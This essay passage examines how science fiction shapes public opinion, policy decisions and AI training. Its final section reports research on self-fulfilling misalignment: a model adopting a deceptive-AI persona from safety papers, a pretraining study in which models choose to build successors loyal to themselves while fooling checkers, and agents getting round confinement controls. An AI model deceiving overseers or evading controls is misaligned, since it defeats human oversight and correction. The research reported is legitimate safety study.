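The film is more accurate about what software can do than about the goals it might have. An agent can take over the body of anyone still connected to the Matrix, so killing one achieves very little. Real AI systems are also hard to count, since a developer can run thousands of copies of one model. Neo learns kung fu in a few hours when Tank, the ship's operator, loads it into his brain. People can't learn this way, but the scene describes software well, because once developers have trained a model to do something, every copy can do it.

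The film's hope rests on Neo, the one person who can beat the agents. Hackenburg and colleagues compared 275 human persuaders with an AI and found none who could beat it. The best, a debater who had practised against the AI and studied what it would have written in his or her place, moved opinions by an estimated 9.9 points, against 13.9 for the AI. As a group, the coached debaters matched the AI only when the researchers made it write short messages at human speed. Morpheus tells Neo that agents will never be as strong or as fast as he can be, because they live in a world built on rules. Limits on the AI did help the humans in the experiment, but only because the researchers were able to impose them.

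## Do the stories change what the public expects of AI?

Some critics of *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* think such films make people too afraid of rebellious machines, while others think they make people unable to take the danger seriously. Both groups assume that films change what people believe about AI, and researchers have been testing that assumption since at least 2011.

A film might change what people picture, what they fear or what they support. Suppose a hospital buys a program that reads X-rays. A patient who has seen *The Terminator* might picture a metal skull when she hears about it, feel afraid, or sign a petition to have the program removed. She could do any of these without the others, for example by picturing the skull but booking her X-ray without fear. A researcher who asks only what people picture may therefore conclude that films matter a great deal, while another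 who asks only what people support may conclude that they hardly matter.

### Why the effect is hard to measure

People's feelings about technology influence which films they watch. If robot enthusiasts watch more robot films than other people do, a survey will find that viewers of these films like robots, even if no film changed anyone's mind.

It is also hard to measure the stories' effect by comparing people who have been exposed to them with people who haven't, because almost everyone has. One student interviewed for *Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026) said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Another, who didn't watch science fiction, had heard about machine takeovers from other people and from jokes on the internet.

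Most adults also saw their first fictional killer robot long before any researcher questioned them. A survey of what people watch now will miss the effect of seeing *2001* at age twelve.

### What fans think of robots

In *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them* (2011), Riek, Adams and Robinson asked 287 people which of twelve robot films they had seen and how they felt about robots. People who had seen more of the films had less negative attitudes, although about half the films portray robots as a threat. The correlation was −0.28, so differences in film watching could account for about 8 per cent of the variation in attitudes.

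Almost half of the people in Riek and colleagues' study had bought tickets to a secret film screening in London, which turned out to be *Blade Runner*. They filled in the questionnaire just before entering a room with a real robot, so they were not a cross-section of the public. The researchers acknowledge that people who enjoy science fiction may already have been interested in technology. When they looked at each film separately, only *Bicentennial Man*, *Moon* and *WALL-E*, which all have sympathetic robots, were associated with warmer attitudes towards robots. People who had seen *The Terminator* or *2001* felt no differently about robots from people who had not.

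Science fiction fans can also be keen on technologies that fiction portrays as horrible. In episodes of the television series *Black Mirror*, people torture human minds uploaded to computers or keep them as servants. In a February 2024 survey of 1,015 Americans, support for developing mind uploading was about 0.3 points higher on a five-point scale for each step up a four-step scale of science fiction viewing.

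Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022), in *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, asked more directly about fear in a survey of 1,222 people in the United States in spring 2020. About half said AI could replace human jobs and 44 per cent said it could conduct surveillance on people, but only 19 per cent said it could take over the world. People who got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to think it could.

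Opinions differed between people who thought entertainment portrays AI realistically and people who thought it doesn't. This comparison uses the counts that Nader and colleagues published and leaves out people who took no side.

| Belief | Found AI on screen realistic | Found it unrealistic |
|---|---|---|
| AI could take over the world | 24% | 19% |
| AI could replace human jobs | 54% | 69% |
| AI could run surveillance on people | 45% | 59% |
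| I could feel affection for an AI | 42% | 15% |
| I am optimistic about the future of AI | 83% | 64% |

Nader and colleagues say people who found screen AI realistic were 2.8 times more likely to be optimistic. That figure is an odds ratio, and it sounds much larger than the difference between 83 and 64 per cent. They also report a statistically significant difference in views about an AI takeover, but a gap of five points between groups of 455 and 175 could easily arise by chance.

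The people who trusted films most were therefore more hopeful than the rest, which doesn't fit the view that films frighten the public. But the survey can't show that films made them hopeful. Someone who already likes the idea of an artificial companion may find *Her*, in which a man falls in love with his operating system, more convincing for that reason.

Viewers also disagree about how a film portrays AI. HAL, the AI in *2001*, kills four people, but when Nader and colleagues asked about its portrayal, 21 per cent called it positive, 19 per cent negative, and nearly half mixed.

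### The same people, six months later

Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, interviewed 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again that autumn. Each time they asked about developing AI, paying for research with public money and banning AI altogether, and combined the answers into a score from 0 (strongly opposed) to 4 (strongly in favour). Interviewing the same people twice let them see whose opinions had changed, which brought them closer to establishing cause and effect than a single survey could.

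Science fiction viewing on its own predicted almost no change in support. Each step up a four-level viewing scale went with a rise of 0.02 points. Allowing for sampling error, watching science fiction nearly every day rather than hardly ever probably went with anything from 0.12 points less support to 0.24 points more. A large average effect is therefore unlikely, at least over those six months.

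Technology news was a stronger predictor of attitudes. People who followed it almost daily ended up about 0.3 points more favourable to AI than people who seldom saw any, after adjusting for their initial views. Brewer and colleagues link this to the tone of the coverage. Of the 114 news stories they examined from the period, 55 per cent presented AI as progress and 33 per cent as a danger that might get out of control.

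An average near zero can hide opposite effects on different people. Among keen followers of technology news, regular science fiction viewers had a predicted score of 2.9, against 2.3 for people who watched none. But among regular viewers, those who often talked about technology with friends and family had a predicted score of 1.8, against 2.7 for those who never did. Brewer and colleagues suggest that menacing machines may be a better topic of conversation than helpful ones. This is plausible, but the scores describe people at the extremes of each scale, and all such combinations together explained less than one per cent of the variation in people's later opinions.

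Brewer and colleagues also asked everyone in the survey for the first thing that came to mind about AI. About 11 per cent mentioned science fiction, including 35 people who named *The Terminator* or its computer, Skynet, and ten who named HAL or *2001*. Regular viewers were more likely than others to mention science fiction but no more likely to mention a danger. People whose first thought was a film were no more opposed to AI than others with similar politics, education and habits.

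These interviews can't rule out that the stories affected people long before 2020. If *The Terminator* made someone wary of machines in 1984, she would have been wary in both March and October 2020, and Brewer and colleagues would have recorded no change.

### Killer robots and other wording

Experiments avoid the problem that people choose which films they watch, because a researcher decides at random who sees what. The simplest experiments test a few words. Campaigners who want to ban weapons that choose their own targets call the weapons "killer robots", and their opponents have accused them of scaring the public with images from films. To test this, the American political scientist Charli Carpenter asked 500 Americans about "lethal robots" and "killer robots" and another 500 about robotic or autonomous weapons, as she describes on the blog Duck of Minerva.

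The wording made almost no difference. Most people disliked the weapons whatever Carpenter called them, and nearly 40 per cent were strongly opposed. With 500 people in each half of the sample, she could have missed a gap of a few percentage points, but the label clearly wasn't the main source of opposition.

Carpenter and Kevin Young later tested the effect of remembering such films, in an experiment they summarised for Good Authority. A representative sample of 1,000 Americans ticked off the films and series they had seen from a list of popular science fiction, which included several with killer robots. Half did this just before giving their opinions on autonomous weapons and half did it afterwards, so only the first half had the films fresh in mind when they answered.

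Asking the film questions first had no significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a great deal of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons than others were, and more opposed still if the film questions came first. Young and Carpenter randomized the order of the questions but not how much science fiction people had seen, so the fans' greater opposition may have other causes. A result that holds only in one subgroup is also more likely to be a fluke, because researchers can usually find some group in which an effect appears.

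If the result is right, it doesn't contradict the surveys in which fans felt warmly about robots, because a fan can love R2-D2 and still not want a drone to pick its own targets. General questions about "robots" or "AI" don't separate the machines a person would welcome from those she would ban.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether describing AI as though it were a person changes how the public sees it. Between January and May 2026, they gave 718 Americans several pages of neutral articles about either language models or the systems that recommend films and products. Where some participants read that nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", others read that nobody understands the mechanisms behind them. Before and after reading, everyone answered questions about who is responsible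 when AI does harm, whether people might lose control of it, and whether it will replace doctors and teachers.

Humanlike wording had no substantial effect on the answers. Another 97 people read articles about catastrophe, one of which compared AI with nuclear weapons, and their views shifted substantially. They also began to describe AI in more humanlike terms. So people can change their minds about AI within an hour if they read an explicit case for being worried.

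But these were factual articles, and Hou and colleagues questioned people immediately afterwards, so the shift might have faded over the following weeks. Small effects of humanlike wording might also build up over years of reading, which researchers can't detect in a single session.

### A story can change a different opinion

In *It’s the End of the World and They Know It*, Jones and Paris (2018) report three experiments with dystopian stories. The stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. Jones and Paris found no evidence for the more familiar worry that such stories make people trust politics less or feel powerless.

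*The Matrix* presents armed revolt as the right response to a system that nobody can reform. A viewer might come out thinking slightly better of rebels but no differently about computers, and a survey about machines would miss that change. *Brave New World* would be less likely to have this effect, because John's riot fails in minutes and he later kills himself. Nobody seems to have tested whether either story changes opinions of rebels.

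### What people picture

Films most clearly affect how people imagine the technology. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues showed 29 students *Robot & Frank*, a 2012 film about an ageing jewel thief with failing memory and the robot that looks after him. Another 27 watched *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a film of similar length about a man who claims to have built a time machine. Both groups then answered questions about robots that help old people.

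Students who had seen the robot film had a much clearer idea of what such robots are for. The difference was a full point on a five-point scale, and it was almost as large two weeks later. But they were not noticeably more willing to use one. Their willingness was 0.16 points higher, and with so few students, the film's true effect could have been anywhere from a decrease of about a third of a point to an increase of about two-thirds.

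The result about clarity partly reflects how the questions were written. One asked whether the students could name chores a robot might do for an elderly person, just after they had spent an hour and a half watching a robot do them. Still, this is how most people learn about machines they have never encountered.

Appel and colleagues also report an indirect effect. Students with a clearer idea of the robots tended to feel that robots fitted their own values, and those who felt this were more willing to use one. However, the researchers assigned only the film at random, so some students may have found robots easier to understand because they were already comfortable with them. Appel and colleagues also point out that a film in which the robot is a dangerous result of human pride might have had a different effect.

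Vicsek and Pinter interviewed 60 students in Budapest, none of them studying science or engineering, half before ChatGPT existed and half in 2024 and 2025. They asked each student to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI and robots, however unlikely, and separately asked what the student actually expected.

Students easily described bad futures with uprisings, machine dictatorships and people with nothing left to do, often by naming a film they assumed the interviewer knew. One answered only, "Like the Matrix!" Their good futures were vaguer and much closer to the present. They hoped for better healthcare, voice-controlled homes, and robots to do the washing-up. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an imagination gap and blame it on a shortage of hopeful stories.

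Of the 60 students, 50 brought up science fiction without prompting. Eight said it hadn't influenced them, and seven of those eight mentioned it anyway. These mentions don't prove influence, because a person can mention *The Terminator* to explain why she disagrees with it.

It is also unclear whether films caused the gap. Disasters may be easier to imagine because they have a plot, with a beginning and victims, while a good future is mostly days when nothing terrible happens. One student gave much the same reason for why filmmakers prefer disasters. The interviewers could have tested this by asking about a subject with no famous films, such as the water supply. If students could describe a poisoned reservoir in detail but had little to say about an excellent one, the gap would reflect how people imagine things in general.

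The students also did not expect what they pictured to happen. Only two called science fiction highly realistic, and six called it entirely unrealistic. The most common view was that films exaggerate something true. Many students placed the worst outcomes 100 or 200 years away, and a few had grown more positive about AI because they found the films so one-sided.

These interviews offer some support to Yudkowsky and others who fear that films make the danger easy to dismiss. Vicsek and Pinter warn that people may dismiss a real problem because it resembles a film plot, though interviews with 60 students in one city can't show how common this is. The complaint that films have made the public obsessed with AI rebellion fits the evidence less well, since far more of the Americans surveyed in 2020 thought AI could replace jobs than thought it could take over the world.

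### What people fear now

Public opinion has changed a good deal since those 2020 surveys. The Pew Research Center regularly asks American adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. In December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT appeared, 38 per cent were more concerned than excited. By August 2023 the figure was 52 per cent. In June 2025 it was 50 per cent, and only 10 per cent were more excited than concerned.

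HAL and the Terminator were as famous in 2022 as in 2023, so old films can't by themselves explain a 14-point rise in eight months. *M3GAN*, a hit about a murderous AI doll, came out during that time, but a chatbot with tens of millions of users seems a more likely cause. Old films may still have given people something to compare the chatbot with.

Differences between countries are also evidence that films don't have a simple effect on attitudes to AI. When Pew asked the same question in 25 countries in 2025, half of Americans were more concerned than excited, but only 16 per cent of South Koreans were, even though South Koreans also watch Hollywood's robot films.

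The public's fears are often closer to Huxley's than to Kubrick's. In June 2025, 53 per cent of Americans told Pew that AI would make people worse at thinking creatively, while 16 per cent said it would make them better. Half thought it would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, and 5 per cent thought it would help. In a survey the year before, 64 per cent expected AI to leave fewer jobs in the United States over the next twenty years. Pew chose these subjects, so the answers don't show how often people worry about them unprompted. The answers also predate the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

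People formed these opinions while AI was becoming part of ordinary life, and the students in Budapest show how that can weaken the influence of films. In 2021 and 2022, many of them had encountered nothing more advanced than Siri and relied on science fiction to imagine more capable AI. The later group, who had used ChatGPT or image generators, talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair decisions. They no longer assumed that machines would never make art, and some worried that machines were already taking over artists' work.

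Using the technology did not reassure everyone. Some students thought it showed how much films exaggerate, while others wondered what would come next if ChatGPT could already talk so well. Vicsek and Pinter interviewed different students each time, so some of the change may come from who took part.

News probably influences what people support more than films do, because it was news that predicted changes of opinion in 2020. If favourable coverage helped raise support for AI then, months of reports about AI agents breaking into companies could lower it now. Nobody has yet measured news exposure, chatbot use and film watching in the same people over several years, so their relative importance is still partly a guess.

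### A study that would settle the question

A better study would take children who had seen few of these films, perhaps eleven-year-olds, assign them at random to school film clubs, and follow them for years. One group would watch films in which AI is dangerous, such as *The Mitchells vs. the Machines*, a cartoon about a robot uprising that is unlikely to upset many parents. A second group would watch films about friendly robots, and a third would watch science fiction with no AI in it. A fourth would watch documentaries that argue AI is dangerous without telling a story, to show whether a plot adds anything to the argument.

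Every year until the children were eighteen, the researchers would ask them to describe a good and a bad future with AI, then say how likely each was and how afraid they felt. They would also ask about particular decisions, such as whether a hospital should use AI to read X-rays or an army should let it choose targets. The researchers would have to compare all the children by the club they were assigned to, including those who stopped coming, because the children who avoided the frightening films might be the ones the films would have affected most.

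The study would need far more people than most of these experiments had. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference between two groups, by the usual statistical standard, the number needed is roughly:

People in each group = 15.7 / d²

Here d is the size of the difference, measured in standard deviations. A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of people's answers from the average, and it was about one point on the scale that Brewer and colleagues used. To detect a difference of 0.2 points, researchers would need about 390 children in each group, or nearly 1,600 in all. They would need to recruit more than that because some children would move away and those in the same club would influence one another. With fewer than 30 students in each group, Appel and colleagues could reliably detect only differences of about three-quarters of a standard deviation or larger.

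Children in every club would still hear about the Terminator from their friends, so the study would measure what watching the films adds for someone who already lives among people who have seen them.

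## What governments and AI developers have taken from the stories

A film that doesn't change the average viewer's opinions could still change policy if a president sees it. At least three American presidents watched a film or listened to parts of a novel before making a decision about technology. Whether these episodes prove that stories matter, as people like to claim, depends on what the presidents would have done anyway.

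### Reagan and *WarGames*

*WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war, opened on 3 June 1983. Ronald Reagan watched it at Camp David the next night. In *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, the journalist Fred Kaplan (2016) used interviews and documents from Reagan's library to reconstruct what happened next. A few days later, at a meeting about arms talks, Reagan described the plot to his advisers and sixteen members of Congress. He asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like it could really happen. A week later, Vessey told him that "the problem is much worse than you think." After months of memos and studies, Reagan signed a directive on computer security in September 1984.

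This is the closest link between a story and a decision in any of these cases, because Reagan asked a question on a known occasion and an official had to answer it. The film-makers weren't lobbying for anything. Parkes, who co-wrote the film, learned about the policy only when Kaplan interviewed him decades later, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Screenwriter Walter Parkes on how fiction can inspire change*.

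The film had less influence on the directive's contents. Vessey passed Reagan's question to Donald Latham, a Pentagon official who became the directive's main author. Latham knew that the National Security Agency (NSA) had long been breaking into Soviet and Chinese communications, and that other countries could do the same to America. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, had warned about networked computers in 1967, sixteen years before the film brought that warning to Reagan. Ware had also helped the screenwriters, who worried that the military would close its computers to outside telephone lines. He told them that some officers left a line open so that they could work from home at weekends.

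The directive, The White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), continued programmes begun under an earlier one. In November 1983 Reagan had also ordered better protection for officials' communications in Washington, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *NSDD-113 on Security of Government Communications*. Congress's auditors, in GAO's *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985), found the 1984 directive broadly in line with a House subcommittee's recommendations. The subcommittee had watched a clip from *WarGames* at its hearings in September 1983, so this agreement may not show that the policy was coming anyway.

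Congress later objected to the policy's choice of who should be in charge, a question on which the film offered no guidance. The directive made the director of the NSA the national manager. Kaplan describes this as control over all the nation's computers, including private ones, though the directive's text only offers businesses encouragement, advice and help. Jack Brooks, a Democratic congressman from Texas, still didn't want a spy agency in that position and got a law passed to override the directive.

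### Huxley in the Oval Office, Hawthorne at the council

In 2001 George W. Bush had to decide whether the federal government should fund research on stem cells taken from human embryos. Jay Lefkowitz, the White House lawyer advising him, read aloud passages about the hatcheries from *Brave New World* in the Oval Office. In Commentary's *Stem Cells and the President* (2008), Lefkowitz recalled that "a chill came over the room". Bush said that they were on the edge of a cliff and should perhaps take only one step at a time. In a speech on 9 August that mentioned Huxley's hatcheries, he announced that the government would fund research on existing cell lines, but not research that required destroying more embryos. A scornful CBS News commentary concluded that the novel, or at least the parts someone had read to him, had influenced the president.

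Brave New World may well have made Bush more cautious, but his policy didn't come from it. Lefkowitz thought the policy began to take shape at a later meeting, on 9 July, when Bush asked Leon Kass about cells that scientists had already extracted. Kass replied that paying for research on them would not make the government complicit in destroying the embryos. Huxley's novel makes no such distinction. Bush had also spent months questioning scientists, doctors, anti-abortion campaigners and the parents of diabetic children. This is Lefkowitz's account, and he chose the passages himself, so he may remember them as more chilling than the others in the room did.

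Bush then made Kass chairman of a new Council on Bioethics. At its first meeting, in January 2002, the council discussed Nathaniel Hawthorne's story "The Birth-Mark" before turning to cloning. In the story, a scientist becomes obsessed with a small mark on his wife's cheek and kills her with the potion that removes it. The columnist William Safire reported in *The Crimson Birthmark* (2002) that the story was required reading for the members, and connected it with the theme of *Frankenstein*.

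*Science and the Pursuit of Perfection* (2002), a transcript from the President's Council on Bioethics, records why council chairman Leon Kass chose Nathaniel Hawthorne's "The Birth-Mark" for discussion. He wanted members to think about the wish to eliminate defects, and to talk as fellow human beings instead of as specialists. William May, who opened the discussion, declined to draw any policy from the story, saying that "novelists do not bake bread or write legislation."

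Several members thought Aylmer was a poor guide to modern research. Janet Rowley, a geneticist, said he wasn't a scientist because he hadn't tested his treatment in a series of experiments. The columnist Charles Krauthammer called him a magician and a narcissist. Daniel Foster, a physician, said he worried much more about companies chasing profit than about scientists chasing perfection. James Q. Wilson, a political scientist, found the story appalling but suggested updating it with a biologist who had good evidence from animals and could prevent a birthmark, correct a short leg, or help a child grow up to dunk a basketball from beyond the free-throw line. Wilson expected the public to welcome the first two and thought the third raised a very different question. His example was more useful to a committee than Hawthorne's story, though the story may have prompted it.

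In July 2002 the council unanimously recommended a ban on cloning to produce children, but it split ten to seven over cloning embryos for research. The majority favoured a four-year moratorium, while the minority would have allowed the research under regulation. Members' responses to Hawthorne's story were evidently a poor guide to their votes. May, who had introduced it sympathetically, joined the minority, and Krauthammer, who had said he felt "rather distant from this story", joined the majority.

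### Biden and *Mission: Impossible*

Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. In the film's opening scene, an AI called the Entity tricks a submarine's crew into sinking their own vessel. Reed said that if Biden hadn't already been worried about AI, the film gave him plenty more to worry about.

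The link between the film and Biden's order is much weaker than in Reagan's case. The film opened on 12 July, and nine days later the White House announced that it was already developing the order. Biden had already met the heads of AI companies in May. Reed also said that aides had shown the president fake pictures of himself and his dog, and software that could copy a voice from a few seconds of speech. The order called for guidance on labelling AI-made content, which is a closer match to those demonstrations than to the threat from the Entity. It also required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

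### Campaigners and killer robots

Campaigners who want to ban autonomous weapons have to decide whether to mention films in public. For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), Charli Carpenter interviewed the campaign's leaders and observed them at important events. On Duck of Minerva, she describes a conference at which Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who defends such weapons, accused the campaigners of relying on pathos and hype. At the same conference, Nils Melzer, an expert from outside the campaign, began his slides with a picture from *Terminator 2*.

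The campaigners used science fiction but also tried to get away from it. They named their coalition the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and in 2014 its coordinator, Mary Wareham, published an article called "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots". The title drew on the films' vivid imagery to present the subject as no longer fiction. The campaigners' main arguments were about whether a machine could tell a soldier from a civilian and who would be responsible if it killed the wrong person, and didn't depend on a robot uprising.

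Carpenter was interested in how fiction supplies the ideas people think with, which political scientists call a constitutive effect, rather than in whether it triggers particular decisions. A diplomat who has never seen *The Terminator* still knows what a killer robot is, and may find the idea hard to take seriously because it is familiar from films. This kind of influence is plausible but hard to measure. After their survey experiment, Carpenter and Young acknowledged that such films may shape the ideas of fans, including themselves, without measurably affecting other people.

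### What developers take

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has praised *Her*, a film about a man's romance with his operating system. In May 2024, when OpenAI demonstrated that GPT-4o could chat and laugh aloud, he posted the single word "her". Scarlett Johansson, who voices the system in the film, then revealed that she had turned down Altman's request to voice ChatGPT, and complained that one of its voices sounded eerily like hers. OpenAI withdrew the voice, but said it had hired a different actress for it before approaching Johansson.

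*Her* clearly influenced how Altman advertised the product, but it may not have influenced what OpenAI built. Apple released Siri two years before the film reached cinemas, so the film-makers were partly imagining a better version of something people already had. Altman's post also left out the film's ending, in which the system admits that it is in love with hundreds of other people and then leaves. Some GPT-4o users had a similar shock when OpenAI replaced the model.

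In 2021 the comedy writer Alex Blechman joked about a company that proudly builds the Torment Nexus from the novel *Don't Create the Torment Nexus*. People who repeat the joke can cite Facebook, which renamed itself Meta that year after the metaverse, a word from Neal Stephenson's novel *Snow Crash*. In the novel, people use a virtual world to escape an America that businesses have divided among themselves. Admirers of a story can copy its technology and ignore its warning. But the joke is weak evidence about why companies build things, because a familiar name helps sell a product that might have existed anyway. Facebook had bought a maker of virtual-reality headsets seven years before it changed its name.

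Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, took a warning from the film *Contact* rather than an idea for a product. His essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) opens with a scene in which an astronomer says she would ask an alien civilisation how it survived its technological adolescence without destroying itself. Amodei thinks that humanity is about to gain enormous power and may not be mature enough to use it, which is close to the simplest form of moral lag. Later in the essay, he criticises people who discuss AI risk in language reminiscent of science fiction.

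Teenagers grow stronger whether or not anyone wants them to, so Amodei's metaphor obscures the fact that AI grows stronger because companies, including his own, train it.

### The argument over slowing down

In September 2026, journalists used the same films to explain warnings from people inside the AI companies. In NPR's *The AI apocalypse feels closer than ever... Hollywood saw it coming*, the presenter Scott Detrow said of *The Terminator*, "friends, we saw the movie." When Jacob Coxon, who had recently left Anthropic, told him that a rogue AI could "utterly dominate us", Detrow thought of *The Matrix*. Yudkowsky had complained about something similar, since Detrow spoke as though a film had shown what happens when people give machines too much power.

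His colleague Geoff Brumfiel was more careful. He said that the human batteries in *The Matrix* make no sense and that he didn't know whether a *Terminator* future was coming. He preferred *Ex Machina*, in which a robot wins a young man's trust and then leaves him locked in a building to die. Viewers realise at the end that nobody knew what the robot was thinking, and Brumfiel saw the same unpredictability in the attack on Hugging Face. The comparison fits only partly, because investigators could read many of the private notes of the agents involved.

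Brumfiel's most useful comparison was with nuclear weapons rather than a film. He said the people who built them knew they were a bad idea but feared that somebody else would build them first. AI developers now describe their own position similarly. On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself. According to the news agency ANI, both men committed their companies to the evaluators, the only one of the three proposals that a company can carry out alone.

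The second version of moral lag, in which institutions are late, fits these companies better. No rule binds all the developers, and a developer that slows down alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival. The first version, in which nobody has yet worked out what is right, doesn't fit because the companies' leaders said what they thought should happen. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also called for mandatory national rules a few days before Amodei's essay. That distinguishes it from the firm that makes subscriptions hard to cancel, which hopes to avoid regulation.

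But a company that only wanted to win could make the same argument about rivals, so it matters what developers have done when they could act alone. In late September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models after its agents got round controls meant to confine them. The pause was costly, and OpenAI didn't wait for its rivals to agree. Anthropic had moved the other way in February. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead. Anthropic already had a rule of its own, so the rule can't have come too late. The developers' conduct on pacing mostly fits the second version, but dropping the promise looks more like the third, in which people know what is right and choose otherwise.

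None of the three versions describes the American government well. Trump heard the case for slowing down and said the country was not going to put on the brakes. If he believes that faster progress is better, he disagrees with Amodei about what is right, and more time for reflection may not change his mind.

### Whether films lead to bad rules

A law-review article argues, by contrast, that decades of films about murderous computers have taught audiences to fear AI, and that this fear distorts policy. It warns that status quo bias might make a pause or moratorium hard to lift, and that licensing might stifle innovation. It therefore recommends that policymakers account for the influence of science fiction before making decisions.

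People who proposed these measures gave reasons that did not depend on the stories. The open letter of March 2023 that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems cited propaganda, lost jobs, and developers' inability to understand or reliably control what they were building. Readers can check whether these reasons are correct without knowing whether films influenced the signatories. The surveys and experiments on public opinion also found little sign that science fiction drives opposition to AI.

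The point about lifting a moratorium is fair, but it doesn't depend on films about robots. It also applies to countries with no rules, which can get used to having none. And it isn't clear how legislators would correct for the influence of a film they saw when they were young. It seems better to do what Reagan did and ask someone who can find out whether the plot could happen.

### Shared pictures of the future

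Some scholars think that stories influence policy more gradually, through what the science and law scholar Sheila Jasanoff calls sociotechnical imaginaries. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) quotes her definition of these as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". For example, a vision of driverless cities becomes an imaginary when many people share it, ministers describe it in speeches, and a transport department has a budget for it.

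Oldenburg and Papyshev compared three texts on AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects a misaligned superintelligence to wipe out humanity, wants international controls and an off switch. The investor Marc Andreessen believes that more technology can solve any material problem, and he associates critics with Frankenstein and the Terminator. The Distributed AI Research Institute wants communities to be able to refuse harmful systems even when engineers can build them. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that these visions of AI narrow the choices that policymakers consider. For example, policymakers who assume that advanced AI is inevitable may discuss how to prepare for it without asking whether to build it.

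This is a sensible account of how a picture could matter, but a close reading of three manifestos can't show that one did. The pictures may also come from the writers' interests. Andreessen invests in technology companies, so he had reason to oppose regulation before he wrote a manifesto against it. The theory is also hard to test if a scholar can credit the fearful picture whenever a government regulates AI and the hopeful one whenever it doesn't.

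Oldenburg and Papyshev also cite Bareis and Katzenbach, who studied policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany and found that all four governments present AI as inevitable and disruptive. Bareis and Katzenbach think such promises become self-reinforcing, because money spent on them has to produce a return. A better test might be to follow one policy through its successive drafts and see whether officials dropped an option because it didn't fit this picture of AI, or because it cost too much or a company objected. Kaplan could trace Reagan's question through the memos that answered it, but most imaginaries don't have a starting point like that.

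## Do the stories change AI systems trained on them?

Researchers can test whether stories change a language model's behavior because they choose the text it learns from. They can pretrain one model on ordinary text and another on the same text without HAL and the Terminator, then compare how the two behave. A comparison this controlled isn't possible for the effect of *WarGames* on a president's policies.

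### How a plot could turn into behaviour

The worry about stories depends on a chain of steps:

1. In pretraining, a model learns to predict a vast body of text. Much of that text is about AI, so the model also learns how AIs in text usually behave.
2. In post-training, the developer turns the model into an assistant, using examples and rewards that cover some situations and miss others.
3. Someone puts the assistant in a situation that post-training missed. It might control a company's email, for example, while an executive plans to shut it down.
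4. The situation resembles the opening of a familiar story. The model continues as such stories usually do, and the AI fights back.

Stories in the training data could change how a model acts even if the model doesn't want anything, isn't afraid, and doesn't have the stories in its prompt. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* gives a small example. Researchers fine-tuned a model (gave it a short extra round of training) on statements that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German and that a company called Latent makes Pangolin. When they told the model that it was Latent's AI, it answered in German. A model might pick up bad conduct from descriptions of itself in the same way.

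Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, set out this hypothesis in March 2025, writing as TurnTrout (2025), in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*. In self-fulfilling misalignment, a model behaves badly partly because its training text describes AIs as behaving badly. Turner worried about blog posts and research papers as well as fiction. He wanted researchers to measure the effect in existing models and compare remedies on a small scale, and a large company to then try the best ones.

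He later told Transformer that the problem was still "pretty hypothetical", though he thought the mechanism was probably real. He had noticed that models misbehave much as people had predicted online. Those people may have been right, researchers may find only the misbehaviour they look for, or the misalignment may be self-fulfilling. The resemblance alone can't show which explanation is correct.

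In one early case, the text does seem to have caused the behaviour, though it was a safety paper rather than a film. While training Claude 4, Anthropic found that the model sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from the company's own published experiments. A commenter on Turner's post pointed out that the model's output included the name Jones Foods, a chicken company the researchers had invented for those experiments. It is hard to see where else the name could have come from.

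### Four models trained on different text

The first controlled test came in January 2026. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compared four models trained on different text about AI. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The first model learned from ordinary text. For the second, the researchers used a list of terms to filter out most discussion of AI, including documents about hostile machines such as HAL. This removed about 9 per cent of the pretraining text. The other two learned from ordinary text plus millions of documents written by other AI systems. One model's documents showed AIs giving in to serious temptations, and the other's showed AIs resisting them.

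The researchers then gave the models thousands of questions with two possible answers. In one, the model had to design its own successor. It could make the successor loyal to the developers' goals, or to the model's own goals while fooling the people who checked. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned answer.

| Text about AI | Main questions | Held-out questions | Main questions after post-training |
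|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Bad-AI documents added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Good-AI documents added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The researchers based the added documents on the main questions but not on the held-out ones. For the results in the last column, they also told each model to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

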